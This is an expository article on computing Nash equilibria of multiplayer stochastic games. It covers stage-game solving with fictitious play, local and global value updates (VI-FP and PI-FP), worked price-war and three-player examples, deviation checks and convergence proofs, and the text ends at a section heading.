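# Computing equilibria of multiplayer stochastic games by solving each state's game and updating the values

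## Stochastic games and the equilibrium to be computed

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, has several players and a set of states. In each period the players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the joint action determine each player's payoff for that period and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two players with exactly opposed interests, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Researchers have since applied it to advertising, pricing and fishery management, among other problems.

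One way to compute a Nash equilibrium of such a game is to guess each state's value to each player, solve the one-shot game at every state using those guesses as the values of future play, update the guesses from the solutions, and repeat. If players discount the future and the guesses stop changing, the solutions form an equilibrium of the whole game. Theorists have proved that the procedure converges for some classes of games and found counterexamples for others. Much of the remaining evidence comes from running the procedure and measuring how good its output is.

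### The model

A stochastic game has n players, a finite set of states and, for each player i, a finite set of actions. When the players choose the joint action a (one action each) in state s, player i receives the reward rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) gives the example of n firms competing for a market. The game they face in one period depends, with some randomness, on the previous period's game and their actions in it. Each firm therefore has to weigh its current profit against its probable position in the next period.

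The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets that trade-off. A reward t periods ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, and a player's payoff is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. A reward of one unit every period forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The discount factor can also represent the probability that play continues after each period. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every step in Shapley's original games had some probability of ending the game, whatever the players chose, and this kept expected payoffs finite.

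When γ = 1, the game is undiscounted and the sum of rewards may be infinite, so the payoff is usually the long-run average reward per period. In games where players receive rewards only on reaching a terminal state, the total reward is finite and serves as the payoff, which is zero if play never ends.

### One player: Markov decision processes

A stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the player looks for one that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. Two classical algorithms find such a policy when the rewards and transition probabilities are known.

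Value iteration starts from any guess v of what the states are worth. One round replaces the value of each state by the best total that a single action can bring there, if the old guesses hold from the next period on:

v_new(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], with the sum running over the next states s′.

Suppose two guesses differ by at most δ at every state. The expected future value of an action is an average over states, so the guesses differ on that by at most δ too. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γδ, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less, which makes the update a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on this space has exactly one fixed point, which here consists of the optimal values. The error falls to a tenth of its initial size in about 22 rounds at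 γ = 0.9 and about 229 rounds at γ = 0.99. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this geometric rate with the slower, sublinear guarantees for methods that learn from sampled transitions.

Policy iteration computes the value of a policy exactly before changing it. Under a fixed policy π, the values satisfy one linear equation per state, V = r^π + γP^πV, where r^π lists the expected rewards and P^π the transition probabilities under π. The solution is V = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π. The algorithm solves this system, switches at each state to an action that is best given the resulting values, and repeats with the new policy. A switch never lowers the value of any state. Since only finitely many policies pick one action per state, the algorithm eventually stops at an optimal policy. A round takes more computation than a round of value iteration, but in practice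 few rounds are needed.

Both arguments depend on having a single maximiser. With several players there is no single maximum to take at a state, so an equilibrium must be used instead.

### Equilibrium in stationary strategies

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile, one strategy for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash defined the concept for games with finitely many pure strategies per player and proved that every such game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

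A strategy in a stochastic game can depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. It fixes one probability distribution over actions for each state, and the player uses that distribution on every visit. A stationary equilibrium is a set of stationary strategies, one per player, that forms a Nash equilibrium from every starting state. Economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium. The space of stationary strategies is far smaller to search but still large, since a player with m actions in each of S states has m^S ways to choose one action per state.

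If no player can gain by switching from a stationary strategy profile to another stationary strategy, no player can gain by switching to a strategy with memory either. This is because when all the others play stationary strategies, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, in which some stationary policy is optimal among all strategies. Restricting attention to stationary strategies does exclude equilibria that need memory, such as one in which firms sustain a high price by threatening to punish any firm that cuts it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, consider it an advantage that empty threats cannot sustain a stationary equilibrium.

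Numerical methods rarely find an exact equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Because ε is in the same units as the payoffs, a value such as 0.01 is informative only when compared with the game's range of payoffs.

### Why it is enough to solve one state at a time

Take any table of numbers Vᵢ(s), one for each player and state, and treat them as continuation values: estimates of what player i will receive from state s onward. They turn each state into an ordinary one-shot game, the stage game, in which the joint action a pays player i

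rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′).

The one-shot deviation principle links these small games to the large one. In a discounted game, if a player cannot gain at any state by deviating once and then returning to the original strategy, the player cannot gain by any deviation, however long or complex. Deng and colleagues prove this from the contraction property. With the other players' strategies fixed, let V be the values of the player's own strategy. If no single deviation helps, a round of value iteration starting from V leaves V unchanged. The only fixed point of value iteration is the optimal values, so the player cannot do better than V.

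From this follows the fact on which the whole method rests. In a discounted game, values V and stationary strategies π form a stationary equilibrium and its payoffs exactly when

1. at every state s, the mixed actions π(s) are a Nash equilibrium of the stage game built from V, and
2. the payoffs of that stage-game equilibrium are again V₁(s), …, Vₙ(s).

To see why, suppose both conditions hold. The second condition is the linear system of policy evaluation for each player. This system has a unique solution when γ < 1, so V gives the players' actual payoffs under π. The first condition then rules out every profitable single deviation, and the one-shot deviation principle rules out the rest. Conversely, the payoffs of a stationary equilibrium always satisfy the linear system. The equilibrium also satisfies the first condition, because a player who could gain by deviating in some stage game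 could also gain in the full game by deviating once and then returning to the equilibrium strategy.

To illustrate these conditions, suppose two firms share a market that is either calm or in a price war. A price war lasts forever, and neither firm earns anything during it. In the calm state, each firm either holds its price or undercuts. If both hold, each earns 2 and the calm continues. If only one undercuts, it earns 3, the other earns 0, and a price war follows. If both undercut, each earns 1 and a price war follows. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let V be the value of the calm state to each firm. If its rival holds, a firm gets 2 + 0.9V from holding and 3 from undercutting. When V = 20, holding is worth 20, so both firms holding is an equilibrium of the stage game. It gives each firm 20, so V = 20 is a fixed point. When V = 1, holding is worth only 2.9, so both firms undercut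 and each gets 1, which makes V = 1 another fixed point. In a third equilibrium, each firm holds with probability of about 0.54, and the calm state is worth about 2.07.

This simple game therefore has three stationary equilibria, and the best is worth twenty times the worst. Even with V fixed at 20, the stage game has several equilibria, because a firm does best to undercut when its rival does. Any procedure that solves stage games needs a selection rule, which picks one equilibrium when there are several, and its choice can determine which solution of the large game the procedure finds.

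The principle also has an approximate form. Suppose V gives the players' actual values under π, and no single deviation at any state gains more than ε. Then the first round of value iteration raises a player's values by at most ε, the second by at most γε, and so on, so the total gain from any deviation is at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so a small error in each stage game does not guarantee a small error in the whole game.

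At γ = 1 the characterisation can fail. For example, suppose a single player can either leave and receive −1 or wait and receive 0 for that period, and the game is worth 0 if it never ends. Leaving at once is worth −1, and so is waiting one period and then leaving. No single deviation helps, so V = −1 meets both conditions, but waiting forever is worth 0, which is better. In undiscounted games, a fixed point of the procedure therefore needs a separate check that it is an equilibrium.

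### When an equilibrium exists

Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. Fink proved this in 1964, as did Takahashi (1964) later in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal, in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*. Fink lets each player have a separate discount factor. The proof takes a strategy profile x and computes the best values each player could achieve against the others' strategies in x. Each player faces a Markov decision process, so these values are unique. The proof then considers the set of profiles in which each player's strategy achieves these values against the others' strategies in x. This set is convex and changes with x regularly enough to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives a profile that belongs to its own set. Each player's strategy in that profile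 is a best reply to the others' strategies, so the profile is an equilibrium.

Takahashi allows infinite (compact) sets of actions and replaces discounting with a probability of stopping that stays above some positive number at every state, whatever the players do. The map in this second proof acts on values and strategies together, recomputing the values from the stage games and replacing the strategies with stage-game best replies. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, but not that repeating the map converges to one, even though each application looks much like a round of an algorithm. For example, a quarter turn of a disc fixes the centre, but repeating the turn brings no other point closer to it.

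Fink notes that the argument extends from finitely many states to countably many if costs are bounded. With a continuum of states, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. *Discounted stochastic games with no stationary Nash equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) constructs two examples.

Undiscounted games are much less settled. The usual target is a uniform equilibrium payoff, which is a vector of payoffs such that, for every ε > 0, some strategy profile comes within ε of it and is an ε-equilibrium in all sufficiently long finite versions of the game. Mertens and Neyman (1981) proved that such a payoff exists in two-player zero-sum games, and Vieille (2000) proved it for two-player games in general. Whether one always exists with three or more players was still an open question in 2026. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, July 2026) calls this a foundational open problem and lists the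 special cases with a positive answer, including three-player games with a single non-absorbing state and games in which players move with perfect information. No counterexample was known when Solan surveyed the multiplayer case in *Uniform Equilibrium*.

Researchers have proved that equilibria exist for particular classes of games. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, study games that stay in one state, paying nothing, until some joint action ends them with a positive payoff for every player. They prove that an equilibrium exists under a condition on the joint actions that keep the game going. If two such joint actions are linked whenever they differ in only one player's action, no connected group may form a complete grid, meaning all combinations of some set of actions for each player. For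 stopping games, where players decide when to end a random process, *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that an ε-equilibrium exists with three players. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to four or more players without further conditions.

Even if an undiscounted game has an equilibrium, a method that stores one mixed action per state may be unable to represent it, because the equilibrium need not be stationary. *Quitting Games*, also by Solan and Vieille, contains a four-player game in which each player either continues or quits, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. Its simplest equilibrium alternates between two patterns of play, although the state never changes. *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* (Ganzfried, Laughlin and Morefield, 2019) suggests that the open existence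 question may partly explain why so few people have worked on algorithms for more than two players.

These difficulties do not arise in some undiscounted games. If play must end within a fixed number of periods, backward induction produces an equilibrium. If every joint action in every state has at least some fixed positive chance of ending the game, Takahashi's theorem applies directly to the undiscounted total. Neither argument applies if the players can together keep the game going forever.

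## The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm uses two nested loops to look for values and strategies that meet the two conditions for a stationary equilibrium. The inner loop holds the values fixed and solves the stage game at every state. The outer loop uses the solutions to revise the values.

### The two loops

*Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) introduced the version that later papers call VI-FP. Its outer loop resembles value iteration (VI), and its inner loop is fictitious play (FP), an iterative method for one-shot games. In the pseudocode below, the inner loop stops once no player can gain more than η by deviating from the stage-game solution, and the outer loop stops once no value changes by more than δ.

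```
VI-FP(η, δ)
 1  choose starting values V_i(s) for every player i and state s
 2  repeat
 3     for every state s
 4        for every player i and joint action a
 5           Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_i(s')
 6        run fictitious play on the stage game with payoffs Q(s,·)
          until no player can gain more than η; store the result as π(s)
 7     for every player i and state s
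 8        W_i(s) = expected value of Q_i(s,a) when all players follow π(s)
 9     change = largest |W_i(s) − V_i(s)| over all players and states
10     V = W
11  until change ≤ δ
12  return π
```

All the stage games in a round use the values from the previous round, so a program can solve the states in any order, or several at once. The stage games grow quickly with the number of players. If n players have m actions each, a stage game has mⁿ joint actions, with n payoffs for each. With four players and ten actions each, there are 10,000 joint actions and 40,000 payoffs per state, and computing each payoff requires a sum over the possible next states.

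In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman divide a round into three steps: computing Q from V, choosing strategies given Q, and computing the new V from Q and the strategies. Only choosing the strategies is difficult, since the other steps are arithmetic. Nash-Q, a learning algorithm that Rawat describes, also uses a stage-game equilibrium payoff as the value of a state, but it estimates Q from sampled play instead of computing it from known rewards and probabilities.

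If the starting values are zero, the first round of VI-FP solves the game that ends after one period, the second solves the game that ends after two, and so on. FiniteVI, the algorithm in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2000), uses this to solve games of fixed length. It keeps the strategies from every round, and the players use those from round t when t periods remain. These strategies form an equilibrium of the finite game, whichever equilibrium the algorithm picks in each stage game. VI-FP keeps only the strategies from the last round and applies them in every period, so it relies on the strategies and values converging.

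### Fictitious play in a stage game

Fictitious play imagines that the players meet repeatedly in the same one-shot game. In each iteration, every player finds a best response to the average of the others' past play and mixes it into their own average:

sᵢᵗ = (1 − 1/t) sᵢᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) bᵢᵗ

Here sᵢᵗ is player i's average strategy after iteration t, and bᵢᵗ is a best response to the other players' averages after iteration t − 1. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so some single action is always a best response. To find one, the program computes each action's expected payoff and picks the action with the highest one. At t = 1 the starting strategy drops out of the average, so it affects the result only through the first best responses. By t = 1,000, a new best response changes no probability by more than a thousandth.

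If the averages converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information*, take this theorem from Fudenberg and Levine's *The Theory of Learning in Games*. To prove it, suppose an action has positive probability in the limit. Then the player must have chosen it infinitely often, each time as a best response to the other players' current averages. Those averages approach their limits, and expected payoffs are continuous in the others' strategies, so the action is also a best response to the limits. Each player's limiting strategy therefore mixes only best responses, so the limiting strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

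The theorem concerns the averages, not the actions in each iteration. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, the best responses keep switching while the averages approach one half. The averages always converge in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players they may not converge, so line 6 may never reach its tolerance. Ganzfried and colleagues therefore also allow a fixed number of iterations, or a rule that returns the averages from the iteration with the smallest gain from deviating.

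How close fictitious play comes to an equilibrium in practice depends on the game. In *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Ganzfried (2020) tested it on thousands of one-shot games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. After 10,000 iterations, the most any player could gain by changing strategy averaged 0.007 with three players and three actions each, and 0.054 with five players and five actions each. Counterfactual regret minimization, which chooses actions in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used them before, left gains of 0.008 and 0.066 in the same games. It did better than fictitious play only in two of the three sets of two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play came much closer to equilibrium in structured five-player games, such as pricing and congestion games, with an average gain below 0.001 in seven of the nine families tested. The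 errors on random games are large enough to matter here, because by the bound ε/(1 − γ), a gain of 0.054 in the stage games could mean a gain of 0.54 in the whole game at γ = 0.9.

Other solvers can replace fictitious play in line 6, and different states could use different solvers. Exact methods are practical only for small stage games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses a three-player poker game in which each player receives one card as its test case. An exact solver had solved the version with a four-card deck in 1.1 seconds but failed to solve the five-card version in eight hours. On the larger decks, fictitious play made most of its progress in the first few hundred iterations and then fluctuated. A descent method, which adjusts the strategies to reduce the sum of the players' gains from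 deviating, was slower at first but improved almost continuously. Running 1,000 iterations of fictitious play and then switching to descent brought the largest gain any player could get by deviating below 0.0001.

### Starting values and the selection rule

Kearns and colleagues define the selection rule as a function that takes the payoffs of a stage game and returns one of its equilibria. A rule can choose by payoff, for instance by taking the equilibrium with the largest total payoff or the one that is best for a particular player. Zinkevich and colleagues study rules of this kind for correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device recommends an action to each player. For Nash equilibria, such rules take a lot of computation because the program may have to find all the equilibria before it can compare them. Fictitious play avoids this comparison by returning whichever equilibrium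 its averages approach, so the selection depends on its starting strategies and how it breaks ties.

In the price-war game above, the selection rule and the starting values together determine which equilibrium the algorithm reaches. Suppose fictitious play always starts with both firms holding with probability one half, and both firms have the same starting value V for the calm state. Holding then pays (2 + 0.9V)/2 on average and undercutting pays 2, so a firm holds if V is above 20/9, or about 2.22. If both firms hold, the new value is 2 + 0.9V, which is also above 20/9, and later rounds bring the value to 20. If V starts below 20/9, both firms undercut, and the value becomes 1 and stays there. Starting values of 2 and 3 therefore lead to different equilibria, and neither leads to the third, in which the firms randomise.

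The simplest choice is to start every state's value at zero, as Ganzfried and colleagues do for their naval game. For the poker tournament, Ganzfried and Sandholm start from a formula that poker players use to convert chips into expected prize money. A good estimate can reduce the number of rounds, but the starting values also influence which equilibrium the algorithm finds. In a Markov decision process, a poor start only slows the algorithm, since there is just one set of optimal values.

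### Local and global value updates

Line 8 of VI-FP is a local update. If π(a|s) is the probability of the joint action a when the players randomise independently, the new value of state s is

Wᵢ(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over joint actions and the inner sum over next states. The new value combines one period of rewards under the new strategies with the old values of the next states. News about a reward therefore spreads by only one transition per round. If a prize lies ten transitions away, it takes ten rounds to affect the value of the current state.

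A global update computes what the new strategies would pay if the players followed them forever. It begins by averaging the rewards and the transition probabilities over the joint actions:

rᵢ^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) rᵢ(s, a) and P^π(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a).

Each player's new values then solve the linear system of policy evaluation,

Wᵢ = rᵢ^π + γ P^π Wᵢ.

All players share the matrix I − γP^π, so a program can factorise it once and reuse the result for each player. The old values do not appear in the system and influence the new ones only through the strategies. Ganzfried and Sandholm call the resulting algorithm PI-FP, because this is the evaluation step of policy iteration. It differs from VI-FP only in lines 7 and 8:

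```
PI-FP(η, δ): as VI-FP, with lines 7 and 8 replaced by
 7     build the transition matrix P^π and the rewards r_i^π from π
 8     for every player i, solve W_i = r_i^π + γ P^π W_i
```

Repeating the local update many times without changing the strategies leads to the same values as a single global update. An algorithm can also make an intermediate number of local updates, such as ten, before it solves the stage games again. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the global version for two-player zero-sum games in 1969. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, describe it as Newton's method for closing the gap between the values and the stage-game payoffs. The guarantee that policy iteration never makes a player worse off does not hold in a game, because the other players change their strategies in the same round.

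In a discounted game, the local and global updates have the same fixed points, all of which are equilibria. This is no longer true at γ = 1, where local updates may never correct bad starting values. Ganzfried and Sandholm give an example from the poker tournament, where the first prize is $50. Suppose every unfinished state starts with a value of $100 for each player. No player wants the tournament to end, so they fold almost every hand. The game moves from one unfinished state to another, each still valued at $100 per player. VI-FP therefore stops after one round, even though players who fold forever never receive a prize.

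PI-FP can recover from this start, because it evaluates the strategies afresh. When play never ends, the linear system can have many solutions, because it only relates each state's value to the values of other states. Ganzfried and Sandholm take the smallest non-negative solution, which gives endless folding its true value of 0. They prove that if the strategies in PI-FP converge, the result is an equilibrium even without discounting. The proof shows that policy iteration for any single player, started from the final strategies, would stop at once, which implies that the player's strategy is optimal if its total payoff is non-negative. The leave-or-wait example above does not meet this condition, because leaving gives −1.

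### A three-player example

As an example, we use a game with three players and two states, A and B. In state A, each player either grabs, for a reward of 1, or waits, for a reward of 0. If at most one player grabs, the game stays in A. If two or more grab, it moves to B, where every player gets 0 and the game returns to A after one period. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the algorithm starts with V = 0 in both states. The players are in identical positions, so one pair of values (V_A, V_B) describes them all.

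Grabbing always yields 1 more than waiting in the current period. A player's choice affects the next state only if exactly one of the other two grabs, in which case waiting keeps the game in A and grabbing sends it to B. Waiting therefore gains at most 0.9(V_A − V_B) in future payoffs, so grabbing is dominant as long as V_A − V_B is less than 10/9. The first four rounds of VI-FP are as follows.

| Round | Old values (V_A, V_B) | Grabbing, if one other player grabs | Waiting, if one other player grabs | New values (V_A, V_B) |
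|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | (1, 0.9) |
| 3 | (1, 0.9) | 1.81 | 0.9 | (1.81, 0.9) |
| 4 | (1.81, 0.9) | 1.81 | 1.629 | (1.81, 1.629) |

In every round all three players grab, so the new V_A is 1 + 0.9V_B and the new V_B is 0.9V_A. After three rounds, V_A is 1.81, the payoff from a three-period game that starts in A, with 1 for the first visit to A, nothing for B, and 0.81 for the second visit to A. The difference d = V_A − V_B becomes 1 − 0.9d in each round. If d is between 0 and 1, so is 1 − 0.9d. Since d starts at 0, it stays in that range and never reaches 10/9, so grabbing remains dominant in every round.

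The values approach the solution of V_A = 1 + 0.9V_B and V_B = 0.9V_A, which is V_A = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 100/19, or about 5.26, and V_B = 90/19, or about 4.74. Each round multiplies the largest error by 0.9, so VI-FP takes 60 rounds to bring both values within 0.01 of the limit. PI-FP solves these equations directly and finds the exact values in one round.

To check the result, suppose two players always grab. The game then moves from A to B whatever the third player does. For that player, grabbing in A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 90/19 = 100/19, and waiting once is worth 81/19, which is 1 less. The players have no choice in B. No player gains by deviating once, so all three players grabbing is a stationary equilibrium.

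It is also the only one. Under any stationary strategies, V_B = 0.9V_A for each player, so V_A − V_B = 0.1V_A. A player can earn at most 1 per period, so V_A is at most 10 and the difference is at most 1. Grabbing is therefore dominant in every stage game built from the true values of stationary strategies.

A poor initial guess can still create stage games with several equilibria. If the algorithm starts from V_A = 10 and V_B = 0, a player prefers to wait when exactly one other player grabs. The stage game then has an equilibrium in which all three players grab, and others in which only one does. Suppose the selection rule picks the equilibrium in which only player 1 grabs. The local update then gives player 1 the values (10, 9) and the other two players (9, 9). From the next round on, grabbing is dominant for everyone, and the values again approach 100/19 and 90/19.

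### When to stop

The values can still be inaccurate when they change little between rounds. In the three-player example, the largest change in round k of VI-FP is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm stops after round 45, when the values are still up to 0.046 too low. The stopping test must also cover every state, since V_A does not change in round 2 while V_B rises by 0.9.

For discounted games, the two tolerances limit how much a player can gain by deviating from the final strategies. Suppose the stage-game solutions leave gains of at most η, and the last round changed no value by more than δ. Replacing the old values by the new ones changes the future part of any payoff by at most γδ. A deviation compares two payoffs, so its gain can rise by at most 2γδ. If the new values are the true values of the strategies, as in PI-FP, no single deviation gains more than η + 2γδ. A player's total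 gain is then at most

(η + 2γδ)/(1 − γ).

The same bound holds for VI-FP. Badger and colleagues prove it for two-player zero-sum games with exact stage solutions, where η = 0. Zinkevich and colleagues state a bound without the factor of 2, but that version can fail because a player may have to choose between a state whose value is still rising and one whose value is still falling, and the two errors then add up.

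With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.19 at γ = 0.9 and 2.08 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 it gives no guarantee. The actual gain may be much smaller than the bound. In the three-player example, the gain is zero from the first round on. A program can compute the exact gain instead.

### The deviation check

The deviation check uses the Markov decision process that one player faces when the others' strategies are fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives its components. The reward for an action in a state is the player's expected reward when the others randomise according to their strategies, and the transition probabilities are averaged over the others' actions in the same way. For each player, the check builds this process, finds the optimal values by policy iteration, and subtracts the values of the player's current strategy. The largest difference over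 all players and states is the smallest ε for which the strategies are an ε-equilibrium.

An example from Garrido-Merchán shows why payoffs alone are not enough. In this two-player zero-sum game, play alternates between state 0 and state 1 whatever the players do, with γ = 0.9. In state 0, the row player wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1, the row player's first action gives it 0 if the column player uses the first action and 3 if the column player uses the second. The row player's second action gives it 2 and −1 in the same two cases. Suppose that in both states the row player uses its first action with probability 0.8 and the column player uses its first action with probability 0.25. Solving the linear system then gives the row player a value of 6.71 from state 0 and 7.79 from state 1.

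These figures don't show what either player could gain by changing strategy. The column player's best response to the row player's strategy is to use the second action in state 0 and the first action in state 1. The row player's values then fall to −1.26 and −0.74, so the column player gains 7.97 or 8.53, depending on the starting state. If the row player deviates instead, its best response gains 6.58 or 6.42. The check returns the largest of these gains, 8.53, so the strategies are far from an equilibrium.

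The check requires solving only one Markov decision process per player, which known algorithms do in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. It works for strategies from any source. If the outer loop does not converge, a program can run the check after every round and keep the strategies with the smallest ε so far. A small ε means that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, but the strategies may still be far from those of any exact equilibrium.

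Without discounting, the method used for the check matters. Value iteration is reliable in the tournament setting if it starts from values no higher than the optimal ones. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that the values from VI-FP, a natural starting point, cannot be too low for every player at once, because the prizes have a fixed total. They use policy iteration instead, which can start from the computed strategies. Their check covers every starting state. Ganzfried and colleagues report only the gain from the initial state of their game, which is a weaker test because a large mistake in a rarely reached state hardly affects that gain.

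### FP-MDP: fictitious play as the outer loop

The same single-player problems can also be used to search for an equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm's FP-MDP does this by swapping the two loops. The inner loop finds each player's best response in the whole stochastic game, and the outer loop averages these responses by fictitious play.

```
FP-MDP
 1  choose starting strategies π_i(s) for every player i and state s
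 2  for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
 3     for every player i
 4        build the Markov decision process that player i faces
          when the other players follow π
 5        solve it by policy iteration; store the optimal policy as b_i
 6     for every player i and state s
 7        π_i(s) = (1 − 1/t) π_i(s) + (1/t) b_i(s)
 8     stop if the strategies or values have changed little,
       or after a set number of iterations
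 9  return π
```

FP-MDP never solves a stage game for an equilibrium and does not carry guessed continuation values from one iteration to the next, so a poor initial guess of the values cannot persist as it can in VI-FP. The starting strategies still influence which equilibrium the averages approach. Line 5 also does most of the computation for the deviation check, which reports the gain from switching to bᵢ.

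If the strategies converge, they form an equilibrium because, as in a one-shot game, every action that keeps a positive probability at some state must be optimal there against the limits of the others' strategies. In the three-player example, if the players start by grabbing with probability one half, the strategies converge at the first update, because grabbing is already each player's best response and the first average puts all the weight on it. In harder games, the shrinking weight 1/t can slow progress, because early responses to poor strategies stay in the average for a long time. On the poker tournament, FP-MDP was slower than both VI-FP and PI-FP.

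Ganzfried and Sandholm also describe a variant that adds random noise to the payoffs before each player chooses a best response. This variant guarantees low regret, meaning that over n repetitions a player's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√n. With three or more players, low regret does not imply a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Fictitious Play for Finding Markovian Nash Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) splits games with many players and a continuously changing state into one decision problem per player in the same way, but does not establish whether the strategies converge.

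## Proofs of convergence and the games they cover

No proof shows that the algorithm converges on all stochastic games. The strongest and oldest result is Shapley's 1953 proof that repeated local updates converge in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Later theorems cover more players or more general payoffs, but they require conditions that many games do not meet or guarantee something weaker than a stationary equilibrium.

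### Two-player zero-sum games

A zero-sum game needs only one value per state, because the column player's value is the negative of the row player's. Each stage game is then a matrix of the row player's payoffs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a number v such that the row player has a mixed action that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v, and the column player has one that holds that payoff to at most v. This v is the value of the matrix, and every equilibrium of the stage game gives the row player an expected payoff of v. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) works through the original proof, which has four steps in the notation used here.

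1. If no entry of two matrices B and C differs by more than d, their values differ by at most d. To see this, let the row player use in C the mixed action that is optimal in B. It guarantees the value of B when the payments come from B, so it guarantees at least that value minus d when they come from C. The value of C is therefore at least the value of B minus d, and the same argument works with the matrices exchanged.
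2. Take two guesses V and V′ that differ by at most δ at every state. As with a single player, discounting reduces the difference in the stage-game payoffs to at most γδ. By step 1, the updated values also differ by at most γδ.
3. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point V\* and the values approach it from any start.
4. Suppose the row player always uses an optimal mixed action of the stage game built from V\*. Whatever the column player does, the expected reward for the current period plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state is at least V\*(s). Applying this t times shows that the rewards of the first t periods plus γᵗ times the expected V\* of the state reached are worth at least V\*(s). The last term vanishes as t grows, so the row player guarantees V\*(s) in the whole game. The column player can hold the row player to V\*(s) in the same way.

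Shapley's original games had a chance of ending at every step instead of a discount factor. If s is the smallest such chance, the factor 1 − s takes the place of γ. If no single payment exceeds M, the expected total is at most M/s.

When the stage games are zero-sum, the selection rule does not affect the values, because all equilibria of such a game give each player the same payoff. Kearns and colleagues point out that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another together form an equilibrium. The two players could therefore use different solvers.

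The argument fails at γ = 1. Sorin lists two properties of the undiscounted update, called the Shapley operator: raising the guesses never lowers the values, and adding a constant to every guess adds the same constant to every value. These imply that an update never increases the distance between two sets of guesses, but the distance need not shrink. For two-player zero-sum games, a program can still approximate the undiscounted value by running the iteration with γ close to 1, though this takes many more rounds. This works because the undiscounted value is the limit of the discounted values, a result of Mertens and Neyman that Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) recall in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*.

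### What goes wrong with general payoffs

Step 1 depends on the fact that a player's value in a zero-sum game is an amount the player can secure against any opponent. Small changes in the payments can change this amount only slightly. In a general-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff also depends on the other players' incentives, which a tiny change in the payments can reverse.

With fictitious play starting from one half, the price-war game above has a jump of this kind at 20/9, where the firms switch from undercutting to holding. The update gives 4 just above 20/9 and 1 just below it, so two almost equal guesses can lead to values that differ by 3.

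A different selection rule would move this jump, but some jumps occur under every rule. Suppose two neighbouring factories can each dump waste, which changes the factory's own payoff by g and reduces its neighbour's by 10. If g = 0.01, dumping is dominant and each factory gets −9.99. If g = −0.01, neither factory dumps and each gets 0. Each version has only one equilibrium, so the selection rule makes no difference, yet changing g by 0.02 changes each factory's equilibrium payoff by almost 10. In a stochastic game, g can include continuation values, which change in every round.

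Three-player zero-sum games can have the same problem as two-player general-sum games. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Shapley's proof therefore does not extend to a three-player poker tournament, even though the prize money is fixed.

The update is still a contraction if it replaces equilibrium payoffs with security levels. A player's security level is the most that the player can guarantee whatever the others do. Kearns and colleagues prove that with this change the iteration converges in every discounted two-player game. Each player in effect solves a separate zero-sum game against an opponent who tries only to minimize that player's payoff. In the price-war game this gives 1, because undercutting guarantees 1 and no strategy guarantees more. Each player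 gets a worst-case plan, but these plans are generally not best responses to each other, so they generally do not form an equilibrium.

### Games of fixed length and games without cycles

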